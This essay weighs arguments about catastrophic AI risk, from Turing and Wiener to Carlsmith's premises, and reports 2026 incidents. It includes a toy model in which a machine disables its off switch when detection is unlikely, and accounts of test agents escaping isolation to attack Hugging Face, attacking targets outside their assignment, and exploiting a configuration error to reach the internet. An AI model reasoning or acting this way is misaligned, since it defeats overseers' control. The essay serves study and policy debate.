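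In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim doesn't depend on the faulty calculation. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. With each of roughly 340 million American lives valued at $10 million, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 68 million. The $310 billion a year that Jones suggests as a minimum would have to lower it by about 1 in 11,000 each year. Nobody knows whether it would, and there may not be enough good research to spend it on.

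In these models, larger benefits from AI are a reason to spend more on safety, although people who expect enormous benefits sometimes treat them as a reason to worry less. Suppose the future is worth 100 without the machines and 125 with them. A risk of up to 20 percent is then acceptable, and removing one percentage point of risk is worth 1.25. If the future with the machines is worth 200, the acceptable risk rises to 50 percent, but removing a percentage point is worth 2. Growiec and Prettner's results for logarithmic utility and a 3 percent discount rate show the same pattern.

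| Annual growth with AI | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Share of consumption worth giving up every year to remove a 10 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9% | 71% |
| 10 percent | 20% | 76% |
| 30 percent | 45% | 87% |

Russell's estimate of $13.5 quadrillion has the same implication. If the gain is that large, raising the chance of getting it by one percentage point is worth $135 trillion, before counting any lives. That is more than the world produces in a year.

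A company has much less reason to pay for that improvement than the world does. It keeps the profits from building the machines first, while nearly all the benefit of making them safer goes to other people. Jones compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma: each races because slowing down alone would not stop the others, though all might be better off if everyone slowed down. He suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research, and making international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

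## Concern about risk that rests on possibility and incentive

Taxing AI chips or negotiating a treaty makes sense only if human-level machines might cause a catastrophe. People worried about losing control of machines long before any machine could reason well enough to make that likely. Turing raised the possibility in 1951, the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained in 1960 how it might happen, and Good wrote in 1965 that his hopes for the intelligence explosion depended on humans keeping control.

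### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing gave an early version of the argument that a computer could emulate a brain. He thought the computer would probably have to be at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and he admitted nobody knew how to write the program. He also warned that a machine that could think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, they would feel humbled as a species. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and thought it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, if it came at all.

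Turing went further in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to a society in Manchester. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip people and at some stage take control. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads such remarks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their status, though he thinks Turing sincerely believed that the machines were possible. Turing's remarks therefore support the claim that such machines are possible more than the claim that they are dangerous. He did not explain in either passage why machines in control would harm anyone.

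In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained how machines could do harm without being hostile, or even as intelligent as people. He started with IBM's checkers program, which weighted features such as the number and mobility of its pieces and revised the weights to fit the games it had won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought people might eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only after it had finished its task. The owner of a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points with a policy that destroyed its own country.

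Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to stop had better be sure that its purpose is what they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He also compared intelligent machines to slaves. Slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both clever and obedient, but he thought nobody could have both completely.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, disagreed in the same journal that September. He claimed that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). His claim doesn't resolve Wiener's concern, because the bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified. Later writers worried most about the subsidiary intentions, since a programmer may not foresee what a machine will derive from the goal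 it is given.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959. Although Good saw the danger, he opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

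### From possibility to preparation

These early warnings contain most of an argument that people still use:

1. Machines that reason at least as well as people are possible.
2. They would be so valuable that many companies and governments have reason to build them.
3. People could easily give such a machine the wrong aims, and a capable machine with the wrong aims would be hard to correct.
4. Some of the work that would make this less dangerous takes a long time.
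5. So people should begin that work before the machines exist.

The second step matters because one builder is enough. Suppose 20 groups could each build such a machine, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of deciding not to. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. A treaty could raise that chance by linking the groups' decisions, and people do sometimes hold back. For example, scientists have cloned many other mammals, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned human baby. But few people stood to gain much from cloning babies, whereas human-level machines could be worth trillions of dollars a year.

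A simple example supports the third step, even though Turing's remedy of turning off the power is always available in principle. Suppose that a machine's only aim is to finish some task, and that there is a chance *q* that people will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes with probability 1 − *q*. If it tries to disable the switch, people catch it and shut it down with probability *d*, so it finishes with probability 1 − *d*. It therefore does better by trying to disable the switch whenever *d* is less than *q*, whatever the task is.

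If *q* is 10 percent, a machine that people would catch half the time does better to leave the switch alone, but one they would catch only 1 percent of the time does better to disable it. A machine could therefore cooperate while weak and stop once it was strong, without any change in its aim. If so, the good behavior of weak machines is limited evidence of how strong ones would behave.

Russell defends early preparation by imagining that a superior alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. Almost anyone would think that reply was foolish, even though nobody could yet study the aliens. The comparison is a good answer to people who see no reason to prepare until the machines exist. But humanity knows from the email that the aliens are coming and roughly when, and an argument about AI has to establish both in some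 other way. People also have control over AI that they would not have over the aliens, because they can decide whether to build the machines and how to train them.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims

Bostrom supports the third step with two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of the score that a chess program maximizes, the same search will find losing moves as skillfully as it found winning ones.

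Some critics doubt that this holds for a machine that can reflect on its goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine must have very general intelligence to outwit everybody, but if it never questions a foolish goal, it is intelligent only in the narrower sense of being good at reaching the goals it is given.

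Bostrom's defenders can answer that understanding a value is different from holding it. A good con artist understands what his victims care about better than most people do. A machine that questioned its goals would also need a standard for judging them, which might not be a human one. But the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it gives no reason to expect that a machine people have trained to be helpful will have a terrible goal.

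Bostrom's other claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that the same intermediate goals are useful for achieving very different final goals. Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own thinking and protecting one's goals from change. On this view, machines would be dangerous because they were indifferent to people. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, dismissed the idea of resentful robots as science fiction and pointed out that people need scarce resources to survive.

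Counting outcomes can make the claim precise. Suppose a machine can shut down now or stay on, and staying on lets it choose among three further outcomes. If its goal ranks all four outcomes at random, there is a 75 percent chance that the top-ranked outcome requires staying on. With 99 further outcomes, the chance is 99 percent. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind in 2021.

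The obvious weakness is "at random", since developers who train a machine to stop when asked are trying to avoid a random goal. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that the claim is fragile even for random goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he used decision theory to work out which choices such goals favor. He found a bias toward leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires and keeping options open, but no general bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that this is at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. A machine that prefers to keep its options open may also have no use for controlling a government, and Thorstad has argued in a later paper that theorems like Turner's don't show that real systems would seek the kind of power that could disempower humanity.

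Russell and colleagues have also shown that some machines would have reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine aims to give people what they want but is unsure whether its plan is worth +10 or −8 to them, with equal chances. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 1. If it lets people stop a bad plan, the −8 becomes 0 and the expected value rises to 5, so it should not disable its off switch. This requires people to recognize a bad plan and the machine to have that aim in the first place, which is the hard part. But it shows that resisting shutdown comes from particular aims, not from intelligence itself.

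### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the most forceful current version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They don't claim to know when anyone will build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow an AI system rather than design it. Many different sets of aims would produce the same good behavior in training, and nobody can tell which aims a system has by inspecting the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Similarly, natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up with aims just as far from what its developers rewarded. It would then have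 a use for the planet's energy and materials, and the ability to take them.

The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training may produce unintended aims, but it gives weaker support to the claim that training almost certainly will. Unlike natural selection, developers can test a machine in millions of invented situations and retrain it when it does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that no test can safely include the situation that matters most, in which a machine could overpower everyone, because nobody could retrain it if it behaved badly then.

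Much therefore depends on how suddenly machines would reach that point. Swoboda and colleagues examine an opposing argument, "Checkpoints for Intervention", which holds that people would have many opportunities to step in first. If machines improve gradually, developers can catch bad aims in a machine that is strong enough to do damage but not to overpower people. If machines go from harmless to unstoppable in a single step, or hide their aims at every stage, the checkpoints may not help.

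Others dismiss the concern as a sales pitch by AI companies. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they and others were giving these warnings years before the companies existed, and that they advised Sam Altman and Elon Musk against founding OpenAI. They add that an executive's motives can affect how far to trust the executive but not how a machine would behave. This is right, and it also applies to the people who give warnings, whose sincerity doesn't make their argument sound.

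### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, reaches a much lower probability by assigning one to each premise. He is concerned with systems that can plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

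| Premise | Probability | Does it depend on a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | Yes |
| There will be strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Hardly |
| Systems with safe aims will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Indirectly, because safety research takes time |
| Some unsafe systems will seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Only in having to happen by 2070 |
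| This will go on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% | Only in having to happen by 2070 |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The probability of catastrophe by 2070 is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith first circulated this estimate of about 5 percent in 2021. By 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

Someone who thinks such systems are certain to arrive eventually can set the probability of the first premise to 1, which raises the original estimate to about 8 percent. This figure doesn't require predicting when they will arrive, but a later date might change the other probabilities. If an extra century of safety research cut the third premise from 40 to 10 percent, the total would be 2 percent even with the first premise at 1.

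The third and fifth premises are both at 40 percent, so they have the most room to rise. Setting both to 90 percent and leaving the rest unchanged raises the original estimate from 5 percent to 26 percent. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which ranged from far below 1 percent to more than 70 percent.

Splitting an argument into steps and multiplying their probabilities can bias the result. People often estimate a late step without assuming that the earlier ones have already happened, which makes the result too low. For example, if unsafe systems had done a trillion dollars of damage, they would have to be more capable than most people now imagine, and that should raise the chance that they could do more. A vague premise may make the result too high by hiding several steps that could each fail. *A Review of the Evidence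 for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a separate condition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Without that knowledge, a machine could hardly hold back its bad behavior until it mattered.

Carlsmith's argument is also less exposed to Thorstad's objections to an intelligence explosion, because Carlsmith deliberately puts less weight on very rapid progress and on a single system that dominates the world. Many systems that were somewhat better than people at business, hacking and persuasion might be enough to create the risk.

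### What possibility alone cannot establish

Many disasters are possible, and nobody can prepare for all of them. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about hostile superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His comparison takes incentive into account. People don't need to solve a problem that nobody is causing, but many organizations are spending a great deal to build human-level machines.

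Even then, the argument leaves open how soon the machines will come and how much effort the danger deserves compared with pandemics or climate change. If they were certain to be 500 years away, most preparation could wait. Defenders reply that nobody can be that certain. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a good warning against confident denials, but people remember it because it is unusual. Many predicted technologies, such as routine supersonic travel, have still not arrived decades later.

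Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru object that talk of extinction draws attention from harms that AI already does, including privacy violations and biased decisions. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence for one part of this complaint, that such talk has driven investment in AI. They think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the money and that the rapid development then made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of harm. But a regulator with a fixed staff has to choose between them, and knowing that a harm is possible is not enough to make that choice.

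### Tiny chances of vast losses

A more basic objection is that if the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives a large number. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future human lives. If so, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives on average. By that reasoning, governments should let 9,000 people die to fund a project that is almost certain to achieve nothing. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. However little the victim believes him, he can name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile.

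Most people who worry about AI reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's 5 percent is roughly the chance of rolling a 20 on a twenty-sided die. Their argument also doesn't depend on counting future generations. A research program that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save, on average, 8,000 people now alive. If the program cost $80 million, it would cost $10,000 per life saved.

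This answers the charge that the whole argument depends on astronomical stakes, but it doesn't fully answer a worry about the one-in-a-million figure. Airlines spend heavily to prevent crashes that happen less than once in a million flights, but they have records of many millions of flights to show what works. Nobody has records like that for extinction. The research program might lower the risk by one in a million or by nothing, and it could raise the risk if it helped developers build dangerous machines sooner. Without evidence to choose between these figures, people shouldn't treat any of them as a measurement just because nobody can rule it out.

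The case for a precaution is strongest when argument or evidence supports a substantial probability of harm and it is clear how the precaution would work. Astronomers treat asteroids this way. An asteroid a kilometer across hits Earth about once every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is around 1 in 5,000. That risk justified a modest telescope search, though not reorganizing the economy. The search has found more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids that size.

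### Whether work done early is any use

Safety researchers can hardly test a remedy on a machine that doesn't exist, and they may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. The Singularity Institute suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight, and that faster hardware would not solve it. Much of the later progress came from training larger neural networks with far more computing power. Much early theory also dealt with ideal agents that maximize an explicit mathematical function, which describes a language model poorly. Carlsmith tried not to rely on that picture. If the British government had funded a large safety program after Turing's talk, the researchers would probably have spent the money on rules for machines that nobody ever built.

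But some of the early thinking lasted. Wiener's point about purposes applies as well to a neural network as to a checkers program, and developers still have to solve the problem he described. Other preparation depends very little on a machine's design. Governments can train inspectors, decide who is liable for harm, negotiate ways to verify a treaty and require companies to report dangerous incidents. All of this takes years, and would still be useful if the machines came late or worked differently from today's.

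Uncertainty about how the machines will be designed is a reason to put off detailed technical work and begin with measures that are cheap, slow to set up and useful for many kinds of machine. It is a much weaker reason to put off everything. Waiting until the machines exist gives researchers something to test but leaves them less time, and how much less depends on how quickly capable machines become dangerous.

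### If progress stopped

These grounds for concern would remain even if AI methods stopped improving tomorrow. The case that human-level machines are possible would be just as strong, because it is based on brains and physics. Companies and governments would still want to build them, unless the cost became prohibitive or an enforceable agreement made building them too risky. Any machine that pursued a fixed aim and could foresee its own shutdown would still have a reason to avoid it, because it would be less likely to achieve its aim if switched off.

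Possibility and incentive don't establish that people will build such machines, that training will give them dangerous aims, or that developers will fail to notice in time. A long halt might make those outcomes less likely by giving safety researchers longer to work. The third premise in Carlsmith's list, that safe systems will be much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, needs evidence from the methods developers actually use. There would be good reason to lower his 40 percent estimate if developers could reliably predict how each new, more capable system would behave in untested situations, and reason to raise it if new systems kept surprising them in harmful ways, especially when the systems' inputs suggested that nobody was monitoring them.

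## Concern about risk that rests on what present systems do

Turing and Wiener had to imagine the machines they worried about, but researchers can now watch machines write software, run experiments and sometimes break into other people's computers. Concern based on such observations has practical advantages. Investigators can check whether an incident happened as reported, and forecasters can use a model's rate of improvement to estimate when it will have some dangerous ability. Regulators can see which safeguard failed and require a better one, which they couldn't do if they knew only that a catastrophe was possible.

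### Why Carlini became worried

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, once thought the worry was unreasonable. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), he recalls a 2019 OpenAI dinner on the implications of GPT-2, an early language model, which he attended on Google's behalf to argue that OpenAI was being too cautious. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but Carlini thinks he was right for the wrong reason. He says the model was harmless because it was incompetent, and that the people who worried about its successors had a point.

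He now arranges the possible harms by how capable a model has to be to cause them. Phishing, in which a scammer tricks someone into sending money or a password, needs little more than the models of early 2025. A convincing scam used to take hours or days of research on each target. Suppose that research costs $200 and one target in a hundred pays $1,000. The scammer then takes in an average of $10 per attempt, for a loss of $190. If a model does the research for 50 cents, the scammer makes $9.50 per attempt, and nearly everyone is worth attacking. Mass surveillance would probably take slightly better models, mass unemployment much better ones, and human extinction even better ones.

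Ordering the harms this way makes the concern easier to test, because the later harms become more credible if the early ones appear as models improve. Carlini estimated at least a 10 percent chance that American unemployment would pass 10 percent within five years if governments did nothing, though nobody could prove such a low probability wrong.

He admits that the early harms would be little use as a warning if machines went from generally capable to superhuman within weeks, or if people saw the harms and did nothing. Milder harms are also most likely to come first when the public can use the latest models. By late 2026 the most capable models were available only inside the companies, where a serious accident could happen before the milder harms had spread.

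### Language models and the older arguments

Observation can also make a concern less plausible. In one version of Bostrom's best-known example, a machine has the goal of making exactly a million paperclips. It can never be completely certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for recounting them. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that language models don't behave this way. The models learned by imitating human writing, so their goals in conversation are roughly human, and they don't seem to maximize anything. Salib has also argued that a rational machine might refuse to build a more powerful successor, because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals.

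Salib and Goldstein still see two dangers. Rewarding models for correct answers, much as DeepMind rewarded AlphaZero for winning board games, could pull the models' aims away from human ones. Machines that stayed humanlike might fight people for scarce resources, as people fight one another. Researchers can already look for the first danger by checking whether models become less honest or obedient with more of this training.

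### Systems that are dangerous without being general

A machine may not need anything like human-level reasoning to do great harm. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a model that helps a malicious expert develop a biological weapon but is mediocre at everything else, and concern about such a model doesn't depend on how AGI is defined.

The article concedes that the risk of losing control of AI, unlike the others, depends on AGI. This is plausible if losing control means losing it permanently and everywhere. But a company can lose control of its own agents for a few days much sooner, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

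### The incidents of 2026

While OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

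That motive fits Salib and Goldstein's worry about training with rewards. The attack is weaker evidence of how agents would behave in ordinary office work, because OpenAI had given these agents a hacking task. Trying to understand a score is also very different from seeking power. But the attack gives good reason to doubt that developers can keep agents inside a test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found related behavior in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed attacks on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. The testers had switched off OpenAI's filters against hacking, so the rates don't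 describe the product that customers use. Because the tests counted completed attacks, some of the gap may reflect Astra's greater skill rather than a greater willingness to overstep.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies publish *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the highest level, "Critical", for hacking.

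Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, but it is unclear whether its models have crossed it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. In the public version of its report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A threshold gives poor warning if the company that has to respond to it also decides whether it has been crossed.

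METR also sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to assess the speedup. They concluded that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants and did not hand whole projects over to them.

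This is the best evidence so far for the loop that Good described, but one fast year doesn't show that each improvement speeds up the next. The estimate comes from tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models.

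Outsiders can't check much of this and have to take METR's judgment largely on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said, perhaps rightly, that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster.

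### The pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training after the July attack and moved resources into safety. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. It restarted on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, published by the Russian outlet The Insider. OpenAI also built a system that can stop any model in its research network within 35 seconds. The incident exposed a specific flaw and engineers fixed it, which is how advocates of evidence-based policy hope evidence will be used.

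Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called for laws to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but rejected a complete halt. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer, while smaller research projects continued. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far machines should surpass people.

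Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report that staff at both companies find some unreleased models harder to control and think some may never reach the public. None of this amounts to a general stop, since OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in the same month. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi).

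### When the evidence changes

Both concern and reassurance weaken if the evidence behind them turns out to be wrong. In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* claimed there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician, and concluded that there was plenty of time. It cited Apple's puzzle experiment and a survey in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. The majority in that survey may still prove right. But METR's findings have made the claim about research out of date, and the conclusion that there was plenty of time depended on that claim.

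The Brookings article nevertheless accepted that safeguards would become necessary as machines approached general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in May 2023, when he urged the US Senate to require safety reviews before companies release AI widely. He has long argued that language models are unreliable and need to be combined with symbolic reasoning, but the two views are consistent because an unreliable system can do harm by failing. Carlini expects companies to use machines for jobs they do badly because the machines are cheap. A billion dollars of damage spread over 300 million people would cost each person about $3.30, too little to sue over.

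### Hype

People who dismiss warnings about AI as a sales pitch are suspicious of the pauses too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's postponed training and won't see the training begin, so they can't verify the delay. Amodei announced it eleven days after the company's shares began trading. The shares closed almost 16 percent higher on the day of the announcement, although index funds were also buying them. The company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

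These are good reasons to distrust what companies say about their own caution, but they don't explain away the incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Companies also have conflicting motives, since a powerful model impresses investors but may oblige its developer to adopt expensive safeguards. Anthropic described its research speedup more modestly in public than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if it were hyping its work.

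### Distraction

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) that priorities have to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centers. If the signatories thought the danger required a further scientific advance, inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies should come first. Lazar and his coauthors also warned that rules against future rogue machines could entrench the companies that proposed them.

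They expected that people misusing AI would do any given harm long before a machine did it on its own. The July attack is a partial counterexample, because nobody ordered it. Human misuse may still cause more harm in total.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that machines depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. To do without people, it would need fully automated mines, factories and shipping. People would see each step toward that and could intervene. Nothing in the 2026 evidence suggests the world is close to such an economy. But machines could take control while people still did the physical work, by paying, deceiving or threatening them. Richards and colleagues answer that the way to prepare for this is to fight the manipulation and fraud that AI already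 makes easier.

They also share Gebru's worry about distraction, and think work on extinction risk can crowd out work on present harms but not the other way round. They add that a rule written for superintelligence may be a bad one for present systems. Restricting the open release of models, for example, might keep a dangerous model from spreading, but it might also protect monopolies and make AI harder to study.

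How serious this is depends on how often work on near-term harms conflicts with work on extreme ones. Isolating agents from the internet, monitoring them and reporting incidents reduce both ordinary hacking and the chance of a worse loss of control. Carlini thinks policies against near-term harms would make extreme ones easier to deal with later. Open release is harder because a regulator may have to choose between the two aims, and the choice depends partly on how soon more dangerous models will arrive.

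### How far apart the forecasts are

The fastest well-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which machines speed up AI research and far surpass people by the end of 2027. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi judges that METR's estimate of a doubled pace of AI research is several months ahead of that scenario. He adds that, by naive extrapolation, machines that can fully improve themselves are less than a year away, but allows that the estimate could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

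In July 2026, forecasts on the site Metaculus gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Much of the gap comes from the definitions, since the later date requires a machine that can also assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does. *Superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, the machine has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

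Even the late forecasts allow for human-level machines arriving early. An 80 percent chance overall, with even odds of arrival by 2050 if they do arrive, is roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. A change in the pace of progress can also shift the date considerably. If human-level machines were ten years off at the old pace, they would be about five years off at 1.9 times that pace and nine years off at 1.1 times.

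If machines that reason as well as humans arrive later, the danger is less urgent but no less possible. Suppose a treaty takes ten years to negotiate. If the machines will arrive in 2050, governments could begin in the late 2030s, and until then money may do more good against harms that are already happening. If they will arrive in 2032, it is already too late to negotiate a treaty in time, and governments need quicker measures.

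### If progress stopped or the results were wrong

Some reasons for concern would remain even if no future model were more capable than those that exist now, including the unreleased ones. They would also remain if progress continued but the companies' and evaluators' results turned out to be badly inflated.

| Reason for concern | If progress stopped today | If the reported results were inflated |
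|---|---|---|
| Human-level machines are possible, and many groups want to build them | Remains | Remains |
| People use AI for fraud and surveillance | Remains, and could grow as AI gets cheaper | Remains where investigators have documented it |
| Companies rely on AI for work it does badly | Remains, and could grow as more of them adopt it | Grows, because AI would be less reliable than they thought |
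| Agents break out of their limits | Remains for existing agents | Remains because of the Hugging Face attack, but the simulated attacks count for less |
| Models give dangerous expert help | Remains at its present level | Shrinks to what independent tests confirm |
| AI is speeding up AI research | Goes | Mostly goes |
| Human-level machines may arrive within a few years | Goes, unless progress restarts | Becomes less likely |

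If progress stalled, most of the case for delaying new training would disappear, but the case for legal liability, reports of serious incidents and limits on what agents can access would remain. A stall would also be hard to recognize, because progress could pause for two years while researchers looked for a better method, and then resume. Anyone who had dropped every precaution would then have to start again with less time. Independent testing, with access to the evidence that companies now withhold, would be needed whether results were inflated or accurate.
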